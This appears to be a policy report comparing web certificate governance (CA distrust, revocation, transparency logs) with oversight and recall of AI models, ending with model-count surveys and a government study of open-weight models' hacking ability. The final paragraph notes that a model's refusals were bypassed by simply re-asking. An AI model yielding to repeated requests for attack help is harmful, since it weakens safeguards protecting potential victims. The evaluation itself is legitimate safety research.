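Symantec was harder to distrust because it was the largest CA in the world, with over 30% of all valid certificates. In September 2015 Google discovered that Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google asked Symantec to use CT, correct its incident report and improve its security. The companies never agreed on how many certificates had been improperly issued. Google estimated more than 30,000, while Symantec admitted to 127. According to Grindal and colleagues, some browser representatives felt that Symantec thought itself too big to discipline. Google published its plan for distrust in July 2017, 22 months after the discovery, and spread the change over a series of Chrome releases to avoid breaking many websites at once. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

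On 27 June 2024, Ryan Dickson of the Chrome Root Program set out Google's case against Entrust, a Canadian CA, in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024). He listed rule violations (some of them wilful), late and incomplete incident reports, and broken promises, citing 36 references. The case did not involve an attack. Most of the evidence was already public, since Entrust had to report its failures in Bugzilla and outsiders had discussed them on Mozilla's forum. Entrust had written two reports on how it would improve, but Google thought the second resembled promises the company had failed to keep before. Dickson said the pattern went back more than six years.

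The cut-off for Entrust came on 11 November 2024, after a short delay to match a Chrome release. Google (2024) told website owners to get their next certificate from "one of the many other CAs" that Chrome accepts. Mozilla planned to stop accepting two former Entrust roots for websites in April 2026. By then, *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* listed both under Sectigo.

Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary followed in 2025. Google announced the decision on 30 May and set the cut-off at 31 July. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave similar reasons, including compliance failures and unmet commitments, but in general terms and without Dickson's references. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that both CAs could be removed sooner if they broke any rule before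 their removal was complete. The issuer names that Google told website owners to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet, so an American company's decision affected certificates issued in the name of a government. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) treated the news as another case of CAs failing to learn from what others had been punished for.

The most dangerous case since DigiNotar came in October 2026. A CA normally keeps its root key offline and signs website certificates with the keys of intermediate certificates. On 17 October a researcher using the name Wayne told the root programs that eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were no longer secret. As proof, Wayne had signed the message "We have a problem here" with each key. The company had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out from the public certificates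 and impersonate any website. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), this had been possible since April 2025. Google requires a full audit every year, but an outsider reported the problem, 18 months after the mistake.

Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys on the day of the report, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome received the block through its regularly updated revocation list, without a new version or a restart. Because Google blocked the keys and not just individual certificates, the block also covered duplicates that Sectigo had signed for the same keys.

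Google then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome's list. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reported eMudhra's estimate that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing. eMudhra also announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Root programs and members of the public asked how eMudhra had handled its other keys. Google was not satisfied with the answers, and the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cut-off date for the remaining root.

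Browser makers have acted within days when somebody could impersonate websites, as with DigiNotar, but have taken years to act on habitual carelessness, as with Entrust, especially when the CA had many customers. An AI developer that kept publishing late or vague incident reports would resemble Entrust more than DigiNotar. Google could act against Entrust because it had rules in writing and a public record of Entrust breaking them. A gatekeeper for AI would need both to exclude a developer for carelessness without seeming arbitrary.

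### The everyday failures

Most CA failures never lead to distrust. Serrano and colleagues went through more than 1,300 Bugzilla entries one at a time and found 348 incidents with enough evidence that a CA was at fault. They found another 31 in security blogs and other public disclosures. All but one of the 379 incidents date from 2008 to early 2019. For each, the researchers recorded the CA, the year, the type of failure, its cause and whether the CA had reported it.

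The most common problem, with 146 incidents, was incorrect or badly formatted information in a certificate field. Faulty revocation services or lists came next with 39, followed by late, missing or misleading audit reports with 25. CAs issued false certificates in 12 incidents and might have done so in another 18. The table gives the most common causes the researchers could identify.

| Cause | Incidents | Reported by the CA itself |
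|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 91 | 24 |
| CA misread the rule or did not know of it | 69 | 8 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 5 |
| Mistake by one employee | 37 | 9 |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 | 6 |
| Poor checks on applicants | 24 | 4 |
| Weak security | 15 | 2 |

The 52 incidents classified as business decisions are the worrying ones, because the CA generally knew the rule and broke it to make more money, for instance by selling certificates for intercepting traffic or charging customers to revoke compromised ones. CAs reported only five of these incidents themselves. Auditors are a weak check because the CA is their client, and they lose that business if a harsh report gets the CA removed from the browsers' lists.

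The number of incidents tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017, which Serrano and colleagues see as a sign of chronic problems at CAs. Better detection probably explains most of the increase, as they partly acknowledge, because CT and free checking programs had made faulty certificates much easier to find. The certificates themselves were improving, with the share containing errors falling from over 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017, according to a 2018 study cited by Grindal and colleagues.

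Incident counts are also a poor guide to which CAs deserve exclusion. DigiCert's roots had 60 incidents, by far the most, but DigiCert had issued over 12 million of the certificates then in use and had reported 22 of the incidents itself, and it is still one of the web's main CAs. DigiNotar appears only once in the study's list of false-certificate cases. Entrust had reported six of its eight incidents, tying for the highest self-reporting rate of any CA, yet Google distrusted it five years later, partly because its reports were poor. A public register of AI incidents would probably have the same flaw and make the developers who report most look the most dangerous.

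### Why browser makers ended up in charge

In the early 1990s many lawyers and security experts expected governments to act as gatekeepers for certificate authorities (CAs). Mueller describes a 1994 proposal for a four-layer American system with a national authority at the top. In March 1995 Utah passed a law that made a state agency the root CA and required it to license private CAs. Washington, Florida and California passed laws on the same model, and so did Malaysia.

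Netscape built encryption into its browser in 1995, and online shops then needed certificates. VeriSign, a certificate authority (CA) founded that April, found that it needed no special law because it could settle liability in contracts that customers accepted with a click. In September 1995, Netscape shipped a browser with a built-in list of accepted CAs. Browser makers have kept such lists, and decided which CAs are on them, ever since.

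Governments had also damaged their own case for regulating CAs. The Clinton administration wanted key escrow, in which government agencies would hold copies of private keys so they could read encrypted messages. A 1996 White House draft tied the regulation of CAs to this plan. Campaigners fought key escrow hard, and the dispute limited the government's role in encryption just as the CA industry was forming.

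Mueller's measurements show that the result is far from a system of national authorities. In late 2025 he connected through a server in Beijing and collected certificates from websites under China's .cn domain. Although China insists on controlling its own internet, foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of these certificates.

Grindal and colleagues explain why competing companies cooperate in running the system. One careless CA endangers every website and every browser, so all browser makers benefit from strict rules. But a browser maker that enforced them on its own would show more warnings than its rivals and might lose users, a problem that common rules solve.

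CAs also vote on the rules. A proposal in the CA/Browser Forum needs the support of two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13. All seven browser makers that took part voted in favour, but only 35% of the CAs did, so the proposal failed. Apple then announced that it would enforce the shorter limit in its own software, and Mozilla and Google followed, so the CAs had to comply.

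### The question of a mandate

Serrano and colleagues object that owners of root programs are "judge, jury and executioner" on the web. A few companies write many of the rules, decide who has broken them and can end a CA's business. Website owners and the public have no vote in the Forum, although a bad decision would harm both. Most of these companies are American, and their decisions apply in countries whose citizens have no influence over them.

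Grindal and colleagues reply that browser makers want roughly what their users want, a safe web that works. If browser makers exclude CAs too readily, websites break and people change browsers. They also argue that governments would do worse. No government has authority over the whole web, and some have attacked it. Kazakhstan, for example, used its control of the national telecoms company to make people install a root certificate that it could use to spy on them. The private system dealt with most of the weaknesses that critics had identified in 2011 without new laws.

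This reply is persuasive about governments, but its argument about incentives includes the claim that browser makers do not take part in the certificate market. That claim is too broad, because Google runs its own CA, Google Trust Services. Nothing in the cases above suggests that Google excluded a rival to win its customers. Still, a CA that suspected this could not appeal to an independent body within the system, and Google's announcement about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock gave outsiders few specifics to check.

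People tolerate the arrangement partly because the judgement is narrow. A root program assesses whether a CA checked who controlled a domain name, protected its keys and reported its mistakes, and anyone can read most of the evidence. The same objection would be much stronger against a private gatekeeper that decided for the whole world which AI models were safe.

### What exclusion depends on

Distrusting a CA is bearable because website owners can easily replace it. Certificates from different CAs do the same job, and software can often fetch a new one automatically. Firmaprofesional moved all its website certificates to DigiCert's platform within two months of Google's notice. Replacing Symantec's certificates took longer because they made up nearly a third of the web's certificates. Distrusting Let's Encrypt could cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it had issued 61% of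 the certificates in a sample that Grindal and colleagues took in January 2023. Models are harder to replace than certificates. A hospital that lost the model behind its scan-reading software could find another, but the new one would make different mistakes, and the hospital would have to test it from the beginning.

Exclusion also works because a website certificate is almost worthless unless browsers accept it, so even the largest CAs comply with browsers' rules. Google will accept at most two roots from each CA from September 2027, and on 12 November 2026 DigiCert plans to move new certificates from all its brands to the two roots it will keep. A model, by contrast, is useful even if no one else accepts it. If every model hub and cloud company refused a model, this would hurt a developer that needed customers, but a fraudster with his own copy could still use it.

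Chrome's cut-off date also relies on certificates expiring. Google can leave a distrusted CA's old certificates alone because they will all expire in a year or so, whereas a developer's old models would have no expiry date.

Finally, exclusion works because browsers check certificates by default, though the check has gaps even in browsers. Companies can tell Chrome to keep accepting a distrusted CA on their own computers, and Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's list. The gaps are wider outside browsers. In the eMudhra case, the major browsers were safe even before anyone reported the weak keys, because they require a log entry and the logs contained no certificates signed with those keys. Many other programs that connect to websites do not require a log entry, and many also ignore revocation, so they would keep accepting the compromised certificates until someone updated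 the software.

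## How well revocation and monitoring work when measured on the web

Some programs still ignore revocation, which is one of the web's weak points, and the main browsers mostly ignored it for many years. Researchers have measured what happens after a certificate should no longer be trusted, and whether anyone reads the public logs. Their results matter for AI because they show how strangers behave when a safeguard depends on each of them to act.

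### Getting the news to the browser

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a list of revoked serial numbers signed by the certificate authority (CA). Each certificate contains the address of its list. To check one certificate, a browser has to download the whole list, including the entries for thousands of other websites.

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, measured how much data a browser has to download to check a certificate against a revocation list. They extracted about five million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. Every day for six months, they downloaded the 2,800 revocation lists that these certificates pointed to. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 megabytes.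 Most lists expired within a day, so a browser gained little by keeping a copy.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query in which the browser sends the CA a serial number and gets back a short signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. This uses far less data, but the page has to wait for the answer, and the user loses some privacy.

The hardest problem was deciding what a browser should do when a CA didn't respond to a revocation check. If the browser refused to connect, users would think it was broken whenever a CA's server failed. Browser makers therefore chose to accept the certificate, a policy called soft-fail. But a thief with a stolen key usually has to sit between the victim and the website, where he can also block the browser's request to the CA, so the check gave little protection against actual attacks.

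Liu and colleagues tested whether browsers check for revoked certificates by installing their own root certificate in 30 combinations of browser and operating system and running 244 test cases. No mobile browser checked revocation. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Liu and colleagues wanted browsers to refuse the connection in that situation, partly because angry customers would then push CAs to run reliable revocation servers. Browser makers objected that those servers would become single points of failure and attractive targets.

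In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and attaches it to the connection. This protects the visitor's privacy and removes most of the delay, but a thief can leave the answer out. The website's owner also has to switch stapling on, and only about 3% of certificates were served only by servers that had done so.

Google instead sent Chrome a short, hand-picked list, which in 2015 contained 0.35% of all revocations. A short list is good enough for emergencies such as eMudhra's weak keys, but it offers little to a small shop with a stolen key. Choosing the dangerous cases is also hard because, according to Mozilla, CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations.

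Mozilla's CRLite sends Firefox every revocation. By 2025 there were about four million, in some 3,000 lists totalling 300 megabytes, and CRLite delivers the same information in about 300 kilobytes a day. It uses filters, which are compact tables that test whether an item belongs to a set but sometimes wrongly report that it does. Certificate Transparency (CT) logs show which certificates exist, so Mozilla can work out in advance which valid ones the filter would report as revoked and make the method exact by adding a second filter that corrects those errors.

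CRLite also sped up secure connections in Firefox, cutting the median setup time from 56 to 40 milliseconds as it took over most revocation checks. Mozilla then turned OCSP off for ordinary certificates. CAs no longer have to offer OCSP, and Ristić (2025) suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to abandon it may have spurred Mozilla to finish CRLite. By then the web had relied on soft-fail for well over a decade.

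### What website owners did after Heartbleed

Revocation also usually depends on the website owner asking for it. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of web servers. An attacker could send a malformed message to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, and could do so repeatedly without leaving a trace. That memory might contain the server's private key, so every owner of a vulnerable server had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

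Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They studied 628,692 valid certificates from 166,124 of the million most popular domains. By the end of April, about 90% of the affected certificates were on servers whose owners had fixed the software, but owners had replaced only 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

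The drop from 90% to 13% probably occurred because owners could see a benefit from patching but not from revocation. Anybody could attack an unpatched server, and the fix came as a normal software update. With revocation, administrators could tell themselves that browsers rarely checked anyway. Liu and colleagues describe this as a deadlock, since browser makers used the rarity of revocations as a reason not to check for them.

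Some owners who responded to Heartbleed made mistakes. About 4% of the replacement certificates reused the old key, so anyone who had stolen that key could still use it. In 60% of cases the owner got a new certificate but did not revoke the old one. Revocations also dipped every weekend, even in the first weeks after Heartbleed. 95% of the CAs' revocation lists were less than a day old, so the CAs were not causing the delay.

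By 28 April, the number of domains revoking certificates had fallen almost to its usual level, so most owners who were going to revoke had presumably done so. The owners of popular sites did somewhat better. Cloudflare, a large company, accounted for 19,384 revocations in a single batch.

### DigiCert's five days

CAs can also revoke certificates on their own initiative, and industry rules sometimes require revocation within 24 hours. DigiCert had to do this in July 2024 because of a missing underscore.

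CAs can confirm that someone controls a domain by checking for a random value. In one version of this check, the value must start with an underscore so that it can never match a real address. DigiCert (2024) told its customers that it had left out the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant checks after redesigning its systems in 2019. The random values had at least 150 bits, so the chance of a match was negligible. But the rule still applied, and DigiCert announced that "No extensions or delays are permitted."

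About 21 hours after warning customers, DigiCert granted a delay. According to the company's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), several large customers said they could not replace their certificates in time without disrupting critical services. One of them, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a court order that temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave all customers up to 120 hours and revoked all 83,267 certificates by 3 August, taking five days instead of one.

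The order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert had no procedure for deciding who else deserved more time. After it made an exception, so many customers reported exceptional circumstances that its staff could not assess them before the new deadline. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for phishing. Most customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automatic systems could not finish in a day.

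Google told DigiCert that nobody at Chrome could grant exceptions to the industry's rules, but that this delay alone was no reason to punish it. Google accepted that critical infrastructure was at stake. One critic on Mozilla's bug tracker argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anybody, so that nobody had time to involve lawyers. Others wanted DigiCert to ban customers who went to court.

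The delay did little harm because the flaw was almost purely formal, but the same customers would have been just as slow if somebody had stolen their keys. Let's Encrypt had also scaled back a planned revocation in 2020. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a bug but revoked only 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* counted 26,373 of the affected certificates on publicly reachable servers, nearly 99% of them already revoked. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Censys could still find more than 22,600 on 14 August, eleven days after DigiCert's deadline. Some of these servers may have had few visitors, but the owners would surely have replaced more of the certificates if most visitors' software had rejected revoked ones.

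### Letting certificates expire

Expiry works without anyone making a request or delivering a list, so unlike revocation, it works even when the owner never learns of the theft. Zhang and colleagues recommended shorter lifetimes after finding that some certificates exposed by Heartbleed would remain valid until 2020.

Suppose a certificate lasts L days, its owner uses it until the last day, and nobody revokes it. A thief who takes the key at a random moment can use it for L/2 days on average. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved a timetable that reduces L in steps.

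| Maximum life of a certificate | When it applies | Average time a stolen key stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Until March 2026 | 199 days |
| 200 days | From March 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | From March 2027 | 50 days |
| 47 days | From March 2029 | 23.5 days |
| About 6 days | Optional, already available from Let's Encrypt | 3 days |

These averages are slightly too favourable, because careful owners renew early and the old certificate stays valid after they stop using it. If an owner replaces each certificate after two thirds of its life, a thief who steals the key while it is in use will, on average, steal it one third of the way through the certificate's life. The certificate then stays valid for the other two thirds, or about 31 days for a 47-day certificate.

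The calculation also assumes that each new certificate uses a new key. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. Certificates are public, so a thief who holds that key can present the new certificate as easily as the owner can, even after the old one expires.

The rules don't require CAs to revoke the shortest-lived certificates, and accept a few days of exposure instead. Short lifetimes also make automation almost unavoidable, which is why DigiCert's staff supported them after the events of 2024. But an owner with six-day certificates depends on the CA almost constantly, and a week-long outage at the CA would take down the owner's website too.

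### Logs that nobody reads

Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from stolen keys and false certificates, but someone still has to notice the false certificates. CT leaves this to monitors. In principle any website owner can be one, but Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that an owner would have to download about 28 gigabytes of new log entries a day, even without the less important logs. Most owners who monitor at all use someone else's service.

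Li and colleagues tested five such services in October 2018. They searched each one for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 others chosen at random from the top million. None of the services returned a complete set for every site. For some sites, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the services in these earlier tests missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. In early 2020, Sun and colleagues compared six services over 52 days and found 14 likely flaws. One service was case-sensitive, so a search for www.facebook.com would miss a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although browsers treat the two names as the same. An attacker who knew of the flaw could have hidden a false certificate in a public log. The researchers proposed independent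 "watchers" that would keep comparing the services' answers.

These tests are several years old, and the operators may have fixed the faults since Sun and colleagues reported them. The tests also counted certificates for subdomains and related names, so many of the missing certificates were probably harmless. But an owner who gets an incomplete answer can't tell that anything is missing.

A 2025 case shows that a company can also miss false certificates for simpler reasons. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website names. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and mistyped the address. It revoked five within about half an hour, but one remained valid for more than three months.

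All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs some of those logs and sells a service that alerts customers to certificates like these. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It did not filter alerts well enough for staff to keep up with the company's huge number of legitimate certificates. Because there were too many alerts, Cloudflare had not turned them on for every domain name it owned.

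It took 18 months for outsiders to notice the certificates, at the beginning of September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misfiled two reports before a third, on a public mailing list, reached the right team. Microsoft, which ran the only major root program that trusted Fina, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and users of Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software were not at risk under the default settings. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up names don't require certificates to be logged, so even if Fina hadn't logged these, they would have worked in any such program that trusted Fina.

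### Copies of Mozilla's list

Decisions by root programs also reach some users late, because much software relies on copies of Mozilla's list. Mozilla warns that it does not promise to consider the needs of those who copy its list. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) collected 619 past versions of ten lists of trusted CAs, including Mozilla's, and compared when each one dropped CAs.

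The table shows how long five copies kept trusting three CAs that Mozilla had removed for urgent security reasons. Ma and colleagues treat the dates as approximate because they could not always tell when a version reached users.

| List copied from Mozilla | CNNIC, removed 2017 | WoSign, removed 2017 | Certinomis, removed 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian and Ubuntu | 256 days | Removed 120 days before Mozilla | 332 days |
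| Android | 131 days | 21 days | 430 days |
| Node.js | 271 days | 161 days | 109 days |
| Alpine Linux | No data | No data | 262 days |
| Amazon Linux | 571 days | 461 days | 630 days |

Amazon Linux was almost two years behind at worst. From 2016 to 2018 it also kept restoring sixteen roots with outdated, weak keys that Mozilla had dropped, and Ma and colleagues found no definite reason why.

Distrusting Symantec caused a different problem. Mozilla's list could record a cut-off date for Symantec's certificates. Copies of the list contained only root certificates, with no place for a date, so their maintainers had to trust Symantec completely or not at all. Debian and Ubuntu removed eleven of the twelve Symantec roots within days of Mozilla's change in 2020. Many programs broke and many users complained, so Debian put the roots back. The maintainers of Node.js skipped that update, and so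 kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed at the same time.

The breakage extended beyond websites to NuGet, a Microsoft tool for distributing software components. NuGet was using the copied roots to check software signatures, although Mozilla did not trust them for that purpose. Mozilla could hardly have planned for this, because it had no record of who was using its list or why.

### Recalling something from many independent users

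A recall of an AI model would have to reach model hubs, cloud companies, businesses and individuals, many with their own copies. Experience on the web suggests that the speed of a recall would depend mostly on how many of them had to act. Microsoft and Google can block a certificate for most of their users within a day or so because they control the software that checks it. After Heartbleed in 2014, each owner had to act separately, and owners had revoked fewer than 13% of the affected certificates after three weeks of worldwide publicity. Automation has improved since then, but DigiCert's customers were still replacing most certificates by hand in 2024.

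The list of recalled models would be easy to distribute. Ten thousand hashes of 32 bytes each take up 320 kilobytes, about as much as Firefox downloads for CRLite each day. For a recall to work, the programs that run models would also have to check the list and stop if they could not reach it. The makers of these programs would face the same choice that browser makers faced with OCSP, and a hospital would not buy software that shut down whenever a distant server failed. If the makers chose soft-fail, which lets a program keep running when it cannot reach the list, anyone could keep using a recalled model by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

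When a model is recalled, important users would ask for more time, as DigiCert's customers did. They would often have better reason, because they would need to test the replacement. Refusing all of them would be unrealistic. DigiCert struggled because it had to invent its exceptions during the emergency, under a rule that treated a missing underscore as urgently as a stolen key. A recall scheme could set deadlines according to the danger and decide in advance which services qualify for a delay.

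Partial recalls would be especially fragile. Suppose a developer announced that a model was still suitable for drafting letters but should no longer be used for medical advice. A hub whose catalogue had only the labels "available" and "withdrawn" would have to choose one, and Debian's experience suggests that complaints would push it towards "available".

Approvals that expire would avoid much of this. An evaluator could approve a model for 30 days at a time, and a company's software could refuse to run it without a current approval. If the evaluator found a serious fault, it would only have to stop renewing the approval, which would then lapse even at firms that never read a warning. The people running the model would still have to use software that enforced the expiry date.

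## Surveys of how many AI models exist and how fast capability spreads

An evaluator that approved models for 30 days at a time would need to know how many models exist, and nobody has a complete list. Researchers count what they can see, mostly activity on Hugging Face. Others test how soon open-weight models match the best hosted ones, which roughly shows how long people have to prepare before a new capability leaves its developer's control.

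### Counting repositories

Each model on a hub has its own repository, a page that holds the model's files and usually a description. On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) published a survey of its own site, *State of Open Models*. The AI Wire's summary of the survey, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), gives a total of 2.96 million public model repositories. The total had been 2.43 million at the start of the year, so it grew by about 2,500 a day. The next edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), followed on 30 November. By then the total had passed three million, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In September, about one in seven new repositories of all kinds came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, so the count can grow without more people taking part.

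The number of distinct models is much smaller, because one release can appear in many repositories, in different sizes, formats and degrees of compression. Lambert and Brand (2026) limited *The ATOM Report*, a study of who builds and uses open language models, to about 1,500 "mainline" models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of notable open-weight models, listed 817 from 270 organisations in September 2026. An overseer could therefore be responsible for fewer than a thousand models or more than three million, depending on whether copies and slightly modified versions count.

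### Which repositories people download

Most repositories get very little use. In the August survey, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Checking about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million, would cover nearly everything people download from it. At one hour each, this would take about 25 people working for a year, while inspecting every repository would take about 1,700. An earlier report from March by Hugging Face (2026) found that the top 200 models had 49.6% of downloads, so a very small team could cover about half of downloads.

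The neglected 0.8% of the hub's downloads must still come to at least 29 million for the first seven months of 2026, since Alibaba's Qwen models and one popular search model alone had about 3.6 billion in that period.

Downloads are also a poor measure of risk. That search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads, but it turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, which would be of little use to a criminal. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The strongest open-weight models are mostly in the over-100-billion group, so an inspector who started at the top of the download list would spend months on small, old models.

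The hub counts requests for files, and one user can make many of them. Companies' automatic testing systems repeatedly fetch the same small model, and AI World, which publishes statistics on open models, notes that some people download a model many times to raise its count. The count can also greatly understate a model's use. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and a fraudster needs only one copy. A powerful model with its safeguards removed might have 50 downloads and never come near the 44,000.

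A sensible inspector would start with the most capable models, then examine the models derived from them, whether or not they are popular. This requires knowing which models were derived from which.

### Family trees

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and researchers follow these links back to an original release to count its derivatives. Constellation Research quotes the August survey's figures of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and by the end of November Qwen had over 170,000.

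Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Part of the difference may come from definitions. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* had earlier counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base and over 200,000 repositories that merely carried a Qwen tag. Uploaders can also leave the base model blank, and those with something to hide presumably do. Alibaba would therefore not have a reliable list to start from if it had to warn everyone who had built on a faulty Qwen model.

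Many derivatives are only conversions. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually with each weight stored less precisely to save space. The August survey found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that were signed, so if Qwen signed everything it released, its signatures would match about one in 500 of these conversions. The other converters would have to sign their own files, and users would have to decide which converters to trust.

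The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an automatically written analysis and so a weaker source, estimated how much use such copies get. It credited each download to the developer of the original model. By this count, Qwen had 51% of the language-model downloads it tracked in September 2026, but 38% of Qwen's downloads were of copies in other people's accounts. That share was 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI. A system that verified only original publishers' files would therefore cover most downloads of OpenAI's open-weight models but a minority of Mistral's.

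*Economies of Open Intelligence*, an academic study of Hugging Face's download history by Longpre and colleagues, also points to the importance of these middlemen. According to results presented in Hugging Face's March report, companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these developers compress, adapt and republish other people's models, and so decide what users with ordinary computers can run.

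The same report cites *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, by Choksi and colleagues, which found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. Models from 2022 are nevertheless still popular, possibly because programs keep downloading them long after people have stopped discussing them. If someone found a fault in one of these older models, its publisher might no longer be paying attention.

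Chinese developers now supply much of this material. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year.

Documentation is poor even for well-known models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. According to 凤凰网, the developers of about half of the leading models in the November survey did not disclose their training hardware. An investigator who uses a family tree to trace a model back to its original release may therefore still be unable to find out what went into it.

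### What the surveys miss

A hub can't track a model file after someone downloads it. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports Hugging Face's warning that its figures exclude private deployments, models distributed elsewhere and use through an API, which lets one company's program send requests to a model on another company's computers. For example, Alibaba, which has its own hub called ModelScope, claimed over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion in the year so far. Downloads from other sites might explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check.

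Copies inside companies are even harder to count. An employee can download a model, put it on an internal server and share it with thousands of colleagues, but the hub will record only one download. People also pass copies between computers without using any hub. The surveys also leave out models that developers keep for their own use.

Figures on hosted use fill a small part of the gap. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The ranking counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It covers only OpenRouter's traffic, not direct use of ChatGPT or Claude, so it probably overstates the share of open-weight models.

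Mozilla also surveyed software developers. Of the respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products, and developers complained most often about the cost of computing. Downloading a model therefore does not mean running it as a service, and the number of serious operators must be much smaller than the number of downloads suggests.

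### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by giving an open-weight model a test, finding the earliest hosted model that did about as well, and subtracting the release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

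The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight required an expert with ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

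The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

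AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. V4-Pro lagged further behind on the simulated network but was far cheaper. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but safeguards were hardly an obstacle because AISI simply asked again.

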